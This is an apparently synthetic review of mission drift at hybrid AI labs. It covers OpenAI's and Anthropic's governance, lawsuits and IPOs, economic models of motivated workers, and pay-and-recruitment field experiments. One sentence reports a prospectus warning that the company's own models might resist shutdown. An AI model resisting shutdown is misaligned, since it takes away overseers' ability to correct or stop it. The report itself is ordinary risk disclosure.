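# Mission Drift and Workforce Composition in Hybrid Nonprofit and Commercial AI Labs

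## Mission drift and the structures of AI labs

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from the public purpose it was founded to serve. Much of the research on it concerns social enterprises, businesses with a social aim, such as microfinance lenders that make small loans to poor borrowers. The idea also applies to some companies that build advanced AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, is a company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Both now sell products on a very large scale and raise money from investors, so they are hybrid organizations, which pursue a public purpose and commercial income within one structure.

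As an AI lab's commercial business grows, it needs salespeople, account managers, lawyers and many engineers, who may join for quite different reasons from the first hundred employees. The lab can therefore keep its stated mission word for word while it replaces or outnumbers the people who joined for it. This may have very little effect on its safety conduct if directors, regulators and written procedures determine how the lab behaves. But if careful conduct depends on employees who would rather miss a launch date than ship something they distrust, a change of staff can change that conduct without a board vote.

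Safety culture, the part that depends on employees, is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine whether staff raise, hear and act on risks when they have something to lose by doing so. Suppose an engineer finds, two days before a release, that a test for dangerous capabilities ran with the wrong settings. The engineer has to be willing to say so, the manager has to listen, and somebody with authority has to postpone the release. Managers can write a policy that requires all of this and still have no employees who would follow it. The definition specifies that staff have something to lose because almost any company will fix a problem when doing so requires no sacrifice.

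### What counts as drift

Judging whether a lab has drifted requires knowing what its purpose was, and theorists disagree about how easy that is. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) proposed a general theory of mission drift. In *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied that this theory oversimplifies by treating a mission as one clear purpose that everyone who matters understands and accepts. They argue that most organizations have to manage several objectives.

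Their reply sorts organizations by how they structure their missions. Drift is fairly easy to see in an organization with a single mission. When an organization gives each of several missions to a separate unit, the same decision can look like drift to one unit and good work to another. If a lab moved computing power from safety research to a popular product, the two teams would probably describe the move in opposite terms. When an organization tries to merge its missions into one, it becomes unclear what drift should be measured against. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues give the example of a nanotechnology startup that shifts toward basic research, which an observer could call either a retreat from commercial work or an investment in it.

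OpenAI presents itself as a merged case. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its current structure is meant to ensure that "mission and commercial success advance together". Anyone who accepts that premise will count rising revenue as progress on the mission and will find it hard to call any amount of commercial growth drift. Muhammad Yunus, a pioneer of microfinance, criticized lenders for becoming for-profit companies. By Varendh-Mansson and colleagues' account, the criticism receded once the lenders argued that they needed public capital to reach enough poor people. OpenAI similarly says that it restructured to raise the capital and keep the talent that its mission needs. The argument may be right, but people can accept it without checking what the organization does.

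The two sides also disagree about staff, which matters for the AI labs. The 2019 theory holds that an organization is more likely to act out of character when people inside and around it have different values. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues think the opposite may be true when an organization has several missions, because each group defends its own goal and acts as a guardrail against the others taking over. If the employees who care most about safety are one of those groups, a lab that lets their share dwindle loses a guardrail even though its charter and board stay the same. The guardrail argument is theoretical and comes from a five-page commentary that draws on other people's studies and has no data of its own.

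Researchers also disagree about whether drift can be intentional. Earlier writers treated it as a slow, unintended change that people recognize only in retrospect, and Varendh-Mansson and colleagues object that the 2019 theory blurs the line between drift and deliberate strategic change. OpenAI's legal restructuring was deliberate and public, so under the older usage it would count as strategy, and only a gradual change in daily practice would count as drift. Defining drift by conduct avoids this dispute, because the only test is whether behavior changed and stayed changed. For an AI lab, the practical approach is to focus on one part of its purpose, safety, and check whether the lab tests, delays or discloses less than it used to, given the power of what it is building.

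### Why the nonprofit form seemed to matter

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends and pay good salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus as profit. Economists call this the non-distribution constraint. Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that a charity's board members cannot take a share of its earnings.

The usual argument for barring nonprofits from distributing profits is that donors cannot easily check what their money bought, especially if it pays for famine relief on another continent or for safety research on a technology that does not exist yet. An owner who could keep the savings would be tempted to do the work badly. The ban reduces that temptation and gives donors some reason to trust people they cannot monitor. It also protects researchers who turn down higher salaries or work weekends for the cause, since they are donating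 labor and would not want it to become somebody's dividend. The protection is limited because managers can still spend a surplus on salaries and perks. The ban also does nothing about ambition, and a team that wants to be first to build a powerful system can cut corners even if nobody profits.

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that freedom from financial obligations would let them concentrate on human benefit. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) say they believe this helped the lab recruit leading researchers, among them its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who left in 2024. This is plausible, but it rests on a few famous hires, with no comparison to what the same people would have done if an ordinary company had made the offer.

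### How the labs are built

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit for a little over three years. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees in this capped-profit company could receive returns only up to a set multiple, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The multiple for first-round investors was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive as much as $1 billion before the nonprofit received the excess. Feldman and colleagues cite a newspaper's view that a cap so high might as well not exist.

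The 2019 terms kept part of the old constraint for the board. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The terms loosened the constraint for employees, who could now share in the returns.

Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated separately. According to a forum comment titled *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the figure was by then in single digits. The comment also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change.

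In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in new funding that, Gioino reports, would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let them own shares with no cap on profits. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. At closing the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them own the same ordinary stock, which has no profit cap.

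Others own 74 percent of the Group's equity, but the Foundation still appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Press accounts sometimes confuse ownership with control, as when Gioino writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control". A better reason to doubt the Foundation's control is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At closing, every Foundation director also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI undertook to reduce the overlap by one more director within a year. The directors who oversee the company for the Foundation are therefore largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation also gains from the company's growth through its stake, which was worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), presents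 this as a strength because the better the company does, the more the Foundation can spend on causes such as curing disease.

Two state officials with authority over charities could have objected to the deal but instead secured conditions. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) wanted the safety mission to have "primacy" over the new corporation's financial interests, and obtained a commitment that the nonprofit would keep control. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), that control lasts as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares (Class N). Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group thought the most important was a rule that the new corporation's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety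 and security. It still judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, though much better than the first proposal. The rule covers only decisions that come before the directors, and employees mostly determine which ones do.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a nonprofit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints a majority of its board. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a summary of the company's share prospectus by the technology site The Register, which says the seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. This arrangement protects against shareholder pressure, but it offers less protection if the founders or their thousands of employees change their views on safety.

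Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it has none of these governance structures. It is an ordinary subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and no foundation or trust picks its directors. But it competes for many of the same researchers and sells into the same market. If safety conduct worsened at all three labs at about the same pace, competition would be a more likely cause than anything specific to hybrids.

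### The wording of OpenAI's mission

American nonprofits state their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990. Gioino compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024, which contain six different wordings of the mission.

OpenAI's earliest mission statements, in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, described a goal of advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, free of any need for financial return. They included helping the world build safe AI and sharing plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness in its 2018 filing. In the 2021 version, the goal of helping the world build safe AI became a goal for OpenAI itself to develop and "responsibly deploy" it. The 2022 version described AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the filing for 2024, made public in November 2025, OpenAI replaced the whole statement with one short sentence that gives its mission as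 to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas.

Most attention has gone to the loss of "safely". That word appears in the texts only from 2022, not in every earlier filing as Gioino writes, though every earlier version did contain "safe". The new sentence also drops the phrase about financial return, which had remained through every previous edit. This omission is at least as revealing for a study of commercialization, although a company that had just promised investors uncapped returns could hardly have kept the phrase.

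Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reads the change as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, and argues that it will be hard to hold boards to a duty their mission does not mention. OpenAI responds that the new wording serves the same goal. This response has some merit. The company's public charter had used nearly the same short sentence since 2018, so the edits to the tax return partly reflect language already in use, and the directors' duty on safety now appears in the agreements with the attorneys general. The edits show how OpenAI chose to describe itself, but a tax form is poor evidence of whether its conduct changed.

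### The lawsuit and the share offerings

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued over its move away from the nonprofit form, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued after failing to get control. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, showed how far the company had moved from the non-distribution constraint. Brockman revealed a personal stake worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

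On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he would appeal. Fortune (2026) explained that a three-year limit had run out and that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, so the central accusation remains undecided. A ruling on it would have concerned duties to a charity and would have revealed little about how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

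The verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering. It had not set a date, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quotes a company statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By late October, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) was reporting in *AI* that the offering was expected in 2027.

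Anthropic also filed a confidential draft in June and moved faster. Anthropic (2026) made its filing public on October 26. According to the summary that Tsai quotes, the prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and warned that the company's own models might resist shutdown or create "existential risks". Shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most of any IPO in history, and that the price opened at $111.50 before falling to around $95 that afternoon.

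Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, which may be the important detail for the workforce. An employee who made enough from that sale can afford to quit over a safety dispute, or to risk being fired for raising one. But the same employee still holds the other nine-tenths, which may be a reason to protect the share price, and future applicants will know what the shares are worth, which may attract some who are mainly interested in the money.

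## Theories of who joins, who stays and what they do

People who believe in their employer's purpose will do part of the job without pay. The economists Besley and Ghatak built a model on that observation in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They had schools, charities and public agencies in mind, but the model applies to any employer with a mission. A simplified version is simple enough to work through by hand.

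### Pay and commitment in a single worker

An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success. The worker's disutility from effort is e²/2, so each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the one before. If the project succeeds, the employer gains p and pays the worker a bonus, b, and a worker who cares about the mission also gets satisfaction worth t. The employer cannot observe effort and can pay only for success.

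The worker chooses the effort e that maximizes e(b + t) − e²/2, which is e = b + t. A unit of satisfaction therefore motivates as much as a unit of money. The employer keeps p − b from a success, so it expects to earn (p − b)(b + t). A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less from each success, and the employer's expected earnings are highest when b = (p − t)/2. Effort is then (p + t)/2.

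Suppose p is 0.8. A worker with t = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and gives an effort of 0.6, and the employer expects to earn 0.36. A worker with t = 0 gets a bonus of 0.4 and gives an effort of 0.4, and the employer expects to earn only 0.16. Although a larger bonus makes any given worker try harder, larger bonuses go with less effort across mission-driven organizations, because employers rely on bonuses most when their staff care least about the mission.

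These figures rest on strong assumptions. They leave out the fixed wage, which the employer in Besley and Ghatak's model always sets at the bare minimum. Workers have no savings, so the employer cannot fine them for failure. The employer knows how much each applicant cares about the mission, which real recruiters do not. Workers have no better offer elsewhere (in economists' terms, the outside option does not bind). Besley and Ghatak keep p + t below 1 so that even the ideal level of effort is a valid probability. The figures here do not meet that condition, but this does not matter because the efforts they produce stay below 1.

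Commercialization could lower t if staff get less satisfaction from a success that partly enriches investors, or if they like the new products less than the old research. If t falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the employer does best by raising the bonus to 0.3, but effort still falls to 0.5. The larger bonus makes up for only half of the lost motivation, because making up for more would cost the employer more than the extra effort is worth.

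Commercialization normally raises p as well. If p rises to 1 and t falls to 0.2, effort is 0.6 and the employer earns 0.36, the same as at the start. A change is therefore worthwhile only if p rises by more than t falls, which Besley and Ghatak use to explain why public agencies resist reforms that make financial sense. The same trade-off discourages drift at an AI lab, but only weakly when the potential commercial gain is enormous.

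The assumption about outside offers fits AI labs worst, since rivals compete hard for the same researchers. Suppose a worker's best alternative is worth 0.245. A worker who chooses effort e = b + t gets a net payoff of e²/2, so the employer can match the offer only with a bonus that raises effort to 0.7. That takes a bonus of 0.3 for the committed worker and 0.7 for the uncommitted one. Both then work equally hard, but the committed worker does so for a smaller bonus. If a lab in this position replaced its committed workers with uncommitted ones, its payroll would rise and effort would hold steady. This is only limited reassurance, because a bonus cannot buy every kind of effort.

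### Work that a bonus cannot buy

Managers can measure a product launch by its date, user numbers and revenue, but they usually have nothing to count when an engineer spends an hour investigating a strange result in a safety test, especially if the result turns out to be harmless. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine easily measured work with work that is hard to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which critics fear will lead teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing and drill whatever the exam covers. Another is home remodeling, where contracts rarely reward punctuality, even though it is easy to check, because a builder rushing to earn a bonus would skimp on care and helpful advice.

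Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in the builder's case the best contract is flat pay, with no bonus even for the task that the homeowner can measure. They assume that the unmeasured task is essential and that people like working up to a point, so someone on a flat salary still works a decent week and doesn't mind how the time is split. An engineer on those terms will spend 30 hours on the product and 10 on odd test results if a manager asks. Once the lab adds a launch bonus, each of those 10 hours costs the engineer money, and in the strict version of the model the engineer moves all of them to the product.

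An employer can weaken the incentive to launch products or divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak incentives. A separate safety team on flat pay fits this design. But many safety problems first come up in a product engineer's own work, and that engineer still has little reason to report them.

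The conflict also depends on whether the two tasks compete. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task increases both. Labs that describe safety as good for business are in effect claiming this. They are probably right about everyday reliability, because customers complain when a model breaks. The claim is less plausible for a test that would delay a launch by a month to check for a rare catastrophe and would probably find nothing.

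In practice, some engineers investigate odd results regardless of the bonus, because they care about them. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2015) model an employer who pays for the measured task and a worker who does the unmeasured one purely out of conscience. If v is the strength of that motive and y is the pay rate for shipping, then under one simple cost of effort, where time on each task makes the other more tiring, the amount of careful work is (v − y/2)/0.75. With v = 0.6 and y = 0.4, it is 0.53. Doubling the pay rate lowers it to 0.27, although the engineer cares as much as before. Keeping the original pay rate but replacing the engineer with someone half as conscientious lowers it to 0.13. The numbers are invented, but either change reduces careful work, so an outsider who saw only the decline could not tell whether the lab had changed its staff or its bonuses.

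Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that employers use steep performance pay because they cannot see who is most talented, and such pay appeals most to people who expect to perform well. When firms compete for the same talent, each raises its bonus rate, and the rate ends up higher than is good for the firms. According to the published abstract, this shifts effort away from tasks such as long-term investment, cooperation and risk management. In an account Bénabou and Tirole quote, investment banks that were losing staff to hedge funds copied the funds' pay and moved into their business, and trading with the banks' own money grew from under 20 percent of revenue in 1998 to 45 percent in 2006.

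In Bénabou and Tirole's basic model, a cap on bonuses would solve the problem, but it can leave everyone worse off if employers can switch to less efficient perks. They also find that too little competition is harmful, because a dominant employer makes incentives too weak. AI labs pay largely in shares, which probably distort daily work less than a personal launch bonus would, because one engineer can hardly move a huge company's share price. Promotion may be a stronger incentive than shares if managers promote the people who ship products.

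### When payment changes how a good deed looks

Paying people directly for good conduct can backfire. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole assume that people do useful things for a mix of reasons: they care about the cause, they want the payment, and they want others, or themselves, to think well of them. Observers see the deed and the payment but have to guess the motive. This is easier when someone volunteers without pay, because payment raises the possibility that they did it for the money.

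In the simplest case, people vary as much in their love of money as in their concern for the cause, and the two are unrelated. If the payment rate is y, the share of a person's apparent motivation that observers credit to real concern is 1/(1 + y²). It is 1 for unpaid work, 0.5 when y is 1, and 0.2 when y is 2. So the more a good deed pays, the less it improves a person's reputation. If people care enough about their reputations, this loss outweighs the payment over some range of pay and fewer of them do the deed, though large enough payments still increase participation. In one experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, an offer of about $7 reduced the share of women willing to join a blood donor program from 52 to 30 percent.

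Economists call this effect crowding out. In the model, payment changes the meaning of a deed but not anyone's values, so the effect differs from the popular idea that money corrupts people. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge plenty of evidence that incentives work in ordinary workplaces. Given that evidence and the high pay at AI labs, crowding out is unlikely to keep applicants away. It is more likely to affect small, visible acts. If a lab offered $500 for each safety report, an engineer who would have filed one out of conscience might hesitate for fear of seeming to do it for the money.

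The same logic suggests that high pay makes a resignation more informative. A researcher who gives up a fortune in shares over a safety dispute shows stronger conviction than one who gives up a modest nonprofit salary.

### Who comes, who goes and who speaks up

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organization behaves as it does mainly because of the people in it. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarize the cycle he described. People apply to places where they expect to find others like themselves, recruiters pick applicants who resemble the current staff, and misfits leave, so the staff become more and more alike. Besley and Ghatak reach a similar result without relying on psychology. In their model, workers end up with employers who share their mission because a matched pair produces more than a mismatched one and so can always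 agree on better terms.

Under both theories, an organization that starts with people who believe in its mission should tend to keep them. Rapid growth can break this pattern, because Schneider's cycle depends on who does the hiring. A lab that multiplies its staff in a few years has to let recent hires interview the next ones, and it hires salespeople mostly for their ability to sell. Once the newcomers are a majority, the cycle preserves their character rather than that of the original staff.

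In Besley and Ghatak's model, when new leaders change a public agency's mission, morale and output fall because the staff joined for the old one. Then some people leave, others who like the new mission replace them, and output recovers. The model counts this as a full recovery because it measures only effort. But an AI lab that had drifted and replaced its staff in this way would also look healthy, with cheerful employees and few departures, so low turnover is poor evidence that the original purpose has survived. To guard against drift, Besley and Ghatak suggest trustees, a leader personally dedicated to the mission, and perhaps promoting insiders.

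The staff can also shift the mission. In an extension of the model, leaders choose a mission knowing that people work harder for one they like. Missions can be placed on a scale from 0, where a lab releases models as fast as it can, to 1, where it waits until it has settled every doubt. If the leader's ideal is 0.4 and the staff's is 0.8, the leader does best to choose the midpoint, 0.6. If the staff's ideal is 0.2 instead, the same leader does best to choose 0.3. This result holds only if the leader can make a binding promise about the mission before hiring. Otherwise, the leader picks 0.4 once the staff have joined.

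Employees who dislike a change can quit or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He noticed that exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a declining organization may lose its best critics early. Loyalty slows this loss by keeping them around long enough to object.

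Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats the choice between leaving and speaking up as a game in which leaders can prevent a damaging exit by changing policy. Speaking up is also a burden, but it earns members a share of what everyone gains by avoiding the exit. If leaders would lose little from a departure, there is little to share. One of the 20 people who know how to train a lab's next model therefore has bargaining power that its three-thousandth employee mostly lacks. Growth may weaken individual voices even if every new hire is sincere about the mission. Equity that employees forfeit by leaving keeps critics inside the company but makes their threats to quit less believable.

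### Four channels and an invented lab

Commercial growth can change a lab's conduct through four channels, and each needs different evidence.

| Channel | What changes | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The kinds of people who apply, get offers and accept | Motives of new hires compared with those of earlier hires |
| Dilution | The share of mission-motivated staff, as newcomers outnumber the people already there | Headcount, together with the motives of new hires |
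| Selective exit | Who remains, as mission-motivated staff leave at a higher rate | Departure rates for mission-motivated and other staff |
| Changed behavior | What the same individuals do, because of new incentives or socialization | The conduct of the same people over several years |

A survey that found staff less committed than five years earlier would be consistent with any of them, but the remedies have little in common. Better interviews would not change the incentive created by a launch bonus, and a scheme to retain veterans would barely affect dilution.

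In the earlier model, sorting can worsen as pay rises. With a bonus of 0.2, the job is worth 0.18 to the committed worker and 0.02 to the uncommitted one. If both have an alternative worth 0.05, only the committed worker applies, so low pay deters the uncommitted worker without screening by a recruiter. With a bonus of 0.4, the job is worth 0.32 to the committed worker and 0.08 to the uncommitted one, so both apply.

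Hiring can lower the share of mission-motivated employees even if nobody leaves. In a hypothetical lab with 500 employees, 300, or 60 percent, are mission-motivated. The lab grows to 4,000 with no resignations, and only 25 percent of the 3,500 new hires are mission-motivated. Those 875 people bring the mission-motivated total to 1,175, or 29.4 percent of employees.

Selective exit lowers the share further. If 30 percent of the original mission-motivated staff leave (90 people), along with 10 percent of the others (20 people), and the lab replaces all 110 at the new rate of 25 percent, the share falls to 27.8 percent. That is a drop of only 1.6 points, after dilution had already lowered the share by almost 31. Even if all 500 original employees left, the share could not fall below 25 percent as long as their replacements matched the other new hires.

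Sorting determines how much growth dilutes the mission-motivated share of staff. If 60 percent of new hires were mission-motivated, the lab could grow to any size without dilution. If 40 percent were, the share would fall to 42.5 percent, the same level it would reach if only 25 percent of new hires were still mission-motivated but the lab stopped growing at 1,000 people. A lab worried about dilution can therefore recruit differently or grow less. Headcounts, unlike motives, are fairly easy to find, and some AI labs have grown by a similar multiple.

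Exits may still matter more than the totals imply, because senior people make more of the decisions. Suppose mission-motivated people hold 40 of the lab's 50 senior posts. If half of them leave and 25 percent of their replacements are mission-motivated, the mission-motivated share of senior posts drops from 80 to 50 percent. The same turnover changes the share across the whole workforce by less than half a percentage point.

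A lower share of mission-motivated staff affects safety more when a task needs everyone's effort than when it needs only one person's. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Besley and Ghatak, models firms of two workers that produce nothing unless both make an effort. If only mission-motivated people make an effort, and the lab pairs its staff at random, 36 percent of pairs succeed when the share is 60 percent, but fewer than 9 percent do when it is 29.4 percent. Acting on a safety warning is similar, since an engineer, a manager and an executive may all have to cooperate. Noticing a problem takes only one person. After the share falls, a random team of ten still has a 97 percent chance of including at least one mission-motivated person, and the lab as a whole has almost four times as many of them as before. The theory thus gives more reason to worry that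 a large lab will ignore warnings than that nobody will raise them.

### Why better pay need not drive out commitment

The same model can also support the view that higher pay helps the mission. The researcher described earlier, who cares about the mission and has another offer worth 0.245, would turn down the lab's job at a bonus of 0.2, because the job would be worth only 0.18 even to someone sincerely committed. A bonus of 0.3 is enough to make the job as good as the alternative. Low pay may keep out people who only want money, but it also keeps out committed people with good alternatives, who are often the most capable. A lab that raised its pay could therefore end up with a smaller share of believers, but those believers could be better at the work.

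Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, so they can't settle which effect is larger. The answer depends on whether talent and commitment tend to go together, and on how many committed people had stayed away because of the pay. Field experiments on this question have mixed implications for hybrids.

A mission can also draw talent to a business. Besley and Ghatak cite the Body Shop, a for-profit cosmetics company that publicly opposed animal testing, as an example of where this kind of sorting can be very important. They reason that nonprofit status helps recruitment only because an employer can't easily write its mission into an enforceable contract. By that reasoning, a company that found another credible way to commit to its mission could recruit believers just as well.

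It would also have a selfish reason to do so. In the example with the outside offer, the employer earns 0.35 from the committed worker and 0.07 from the uncommitted one, because the uncommitted worker costs much more to hire. A lab that researchers trust on safety should be able to hire them for less than its rivals pay, and it would lose that advantage if they stopped trusting it. This protection fails if staff don't notice the drift or if the lab can easily afford to pay the difference.

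Commitment to a mission is different from caution. Besley and Ghatak model two kinds of motivated worker, each of whom gets less satisfaction from working for an employer with the other's mission. At an AI lab, a new hire who believes that the technology will cure diseases may be strongly committed to the mission and want every model released sooner. A salesperson who came for the money may follow every step of the release checklist because skipping one could get them fired. To describe safety culture, the percentages in the invented lab would have to measure how many people would accept a costly delay to fix a risk, and an applicant's enthusiasm for the mission is a poor predictor of that.

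## Experiments on pay, mission and recruitment

Economic theory leaves open whether better pay drives away people who care about an employer's purpose. Comparing existing employers cannot settle this, because those that pay more also differ in reputation, location and the work itself. Experiments avoid this problem by advertising the same job on different terms in randomly chosen places and comparing who applies. Governments and charities have let economists do this with posts in poor rural areas, and researchers have run similar tests on online freelancers. The results conflict, and some of the reasons matter for a lab adding thousands of staff.

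### Who responds to higher pay

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most conflict-ridden municipalities. The agents would find out which public services residents lacked and work with existing programs to provide them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi 2013) reports that 65 randomly selected recruitment sites advertised a wage of 5,000 pesos a month, about $500 at the time, while the other 41 advertised 3,750. A total of 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and motives.

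The higher wage attracted more capable people. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than applicants at the low-wage sites, who had earned roughly 3,480, and they scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, which the exam measured by asking how far candidates agreed with 40 statements on topics such as compassion, self-sacrifice and the appeal of politics. That difference was 0.09 of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the government did not have to accept less motivated applicants to get more capable ones.

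Applicants' reports of their own behavior were more mixed. At the low-wage sites, 60.5 percent said they had done charity work in the past year, almost 10 points more than at the high-wage sites. The two groups did not differ in volunteering or in how much they would give a stranger in a hypothetical game. Applicants can easily agree with a noble statement in a job exam, so the charity figure deserves at least as much weight as the questionnaire. The evidence makes a collapse in motivation after a one-third raise look unlikely, but it is too mixed to establish an improvement.

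Higher pay helped to fill posts. Only 43 percent of the people selected for an offer at the lower wage took the job, and the higher wage raised that share by 15 percentage points. This was mostly because candidates were easier to reach a few weeks after the exam, and very little of the gain came from fewer refusals. Applications also rose by 26 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. Together, the two effects imply that raising pay by a third increased the supply of recruits by about 71 percent.

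The higher wage made the most difference for unattractive postings. Among candidates whom recruiters reached, about 80 percent accepted a job more than 200 kilometers from home at the higher wage, compared with 25 percent at the lower one. If money can make up for distance, it can presumably also make up for a less appealing mission, so an employer whose mission had drifted might have no trouble hiring.

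Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found that higher advertised pay discouraged motivated applicants in Uganda. The experiment varied the monthly earnings that BRAC, a large development organization, advertised when recruiting women as community health promoters. One part tested how the figures changed 6,845 women's beliefs about the job, and the other examined which of 4,863 potential applicants applied. According to a summary of the paper, higher figures attracted 36 percent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the vacancy.

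But the women took high earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better, so BRAC was losing people it would have wanted.

Losing strongly prosocial applicants is worse than having them outnumbered. Suppose 100 women apply when the advertised pay is low, and 40 of them are strongly prosocial. If higher pay attracts 36 more women who mainly want the money, the prosocial share falls from 40 to 29 percent, but a good interviewer can still find the same 40 people. If the higher pay also deters 15 of those 40, even a good interviewer can find only the remaining 25.

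People in the two countries probably inferred different things about the work from the pay. The Mexican job was plainly a public service post at either wage. The Ugandan job was more ambiguous because it combined commercial activity with health promotion, as *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) points out. A woman who saw a high pay figure could reasonably guess that the job was mostly selling. Jobs at a hybrid AI lab are similarly ambiguous. If high pay gives applicants a false impression, the lab can correct it by describing the work accurately. But applicants who stay away because the jobs seem to be getting more commercial are not mistaken if the jobs really are changing that way.

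The starting level of pay may matter too. Even the lower wage in Mexico was at about the 65th percentile of local earnings, and the higher one at about the 80th. People who mainly wanted a good wage had reason to apply at either rate, so the raise would have done less to worsen the mix of applicants.

Population differences are another possible explanation. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, higher pay lowers the average motivation of applicants if talent and public spirit are unrelated. It can increase motivation if talented people also tend to be more public-spirited, because higher pay then attracts people with both qualities. The Mexican results fit the second case. But a survey of rural Mexican job seekers cannot show whether talented AI engineers are also more concerned about safety than other engineers.

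### From applicants to recruits

The Mexican data end before anyone started work, so Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure how the recruits performed. Nobody screened for motives either, because the government excluded people with low reasoning scores and then drew names at random within broad groups. A trial in Zambia followed the whole process, from the recruitment posters to the health of the children whom recruits visited.

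In 2010 Zambia created a civil service post, community health assistant, to replace informal health workers, many of them volunteers for religious groups and charities. In half of the participating districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters stressed service with the caption "Want to serve your community?" Posters in the other half stressed the chance of becoming a nurse or clinical officer. Neither version mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set. The experiment therefore tested the appeal of a career rather than a particular wage, although promotion meant much higher pay. The starting wage was later set at $290 a month, while a new nurse earned $530.

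Ashraf and colleagues wanted to know how the posters affected performance by changing who applied. If recruits from the career districts had kept a stronger hope of promotion, they might have worked harder for that reason alone. All the recruits therefore trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. To check that this worked, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16 percent of their beans on career prospects, and the others 12 percent. Twenty-two months later, the figures were 16 and 15 percent.

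The career posters attracted applicants with better exam scores, and 25 percent of them aimed for a higher-ranked health job, compared with 19 percent in the community districts. The applicants recruited by the career posters also scored lower on prosociality, which combined whether they expected to stay in the community with how closely they identified its interests with their own.

Ashraf and colleagues describe the lower prosociality as a finding in their abstract, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The raw gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, larger than the gap in exam scores, but with 48 districts the estimate was too noisy to show whether the career posters put off prosocial people.

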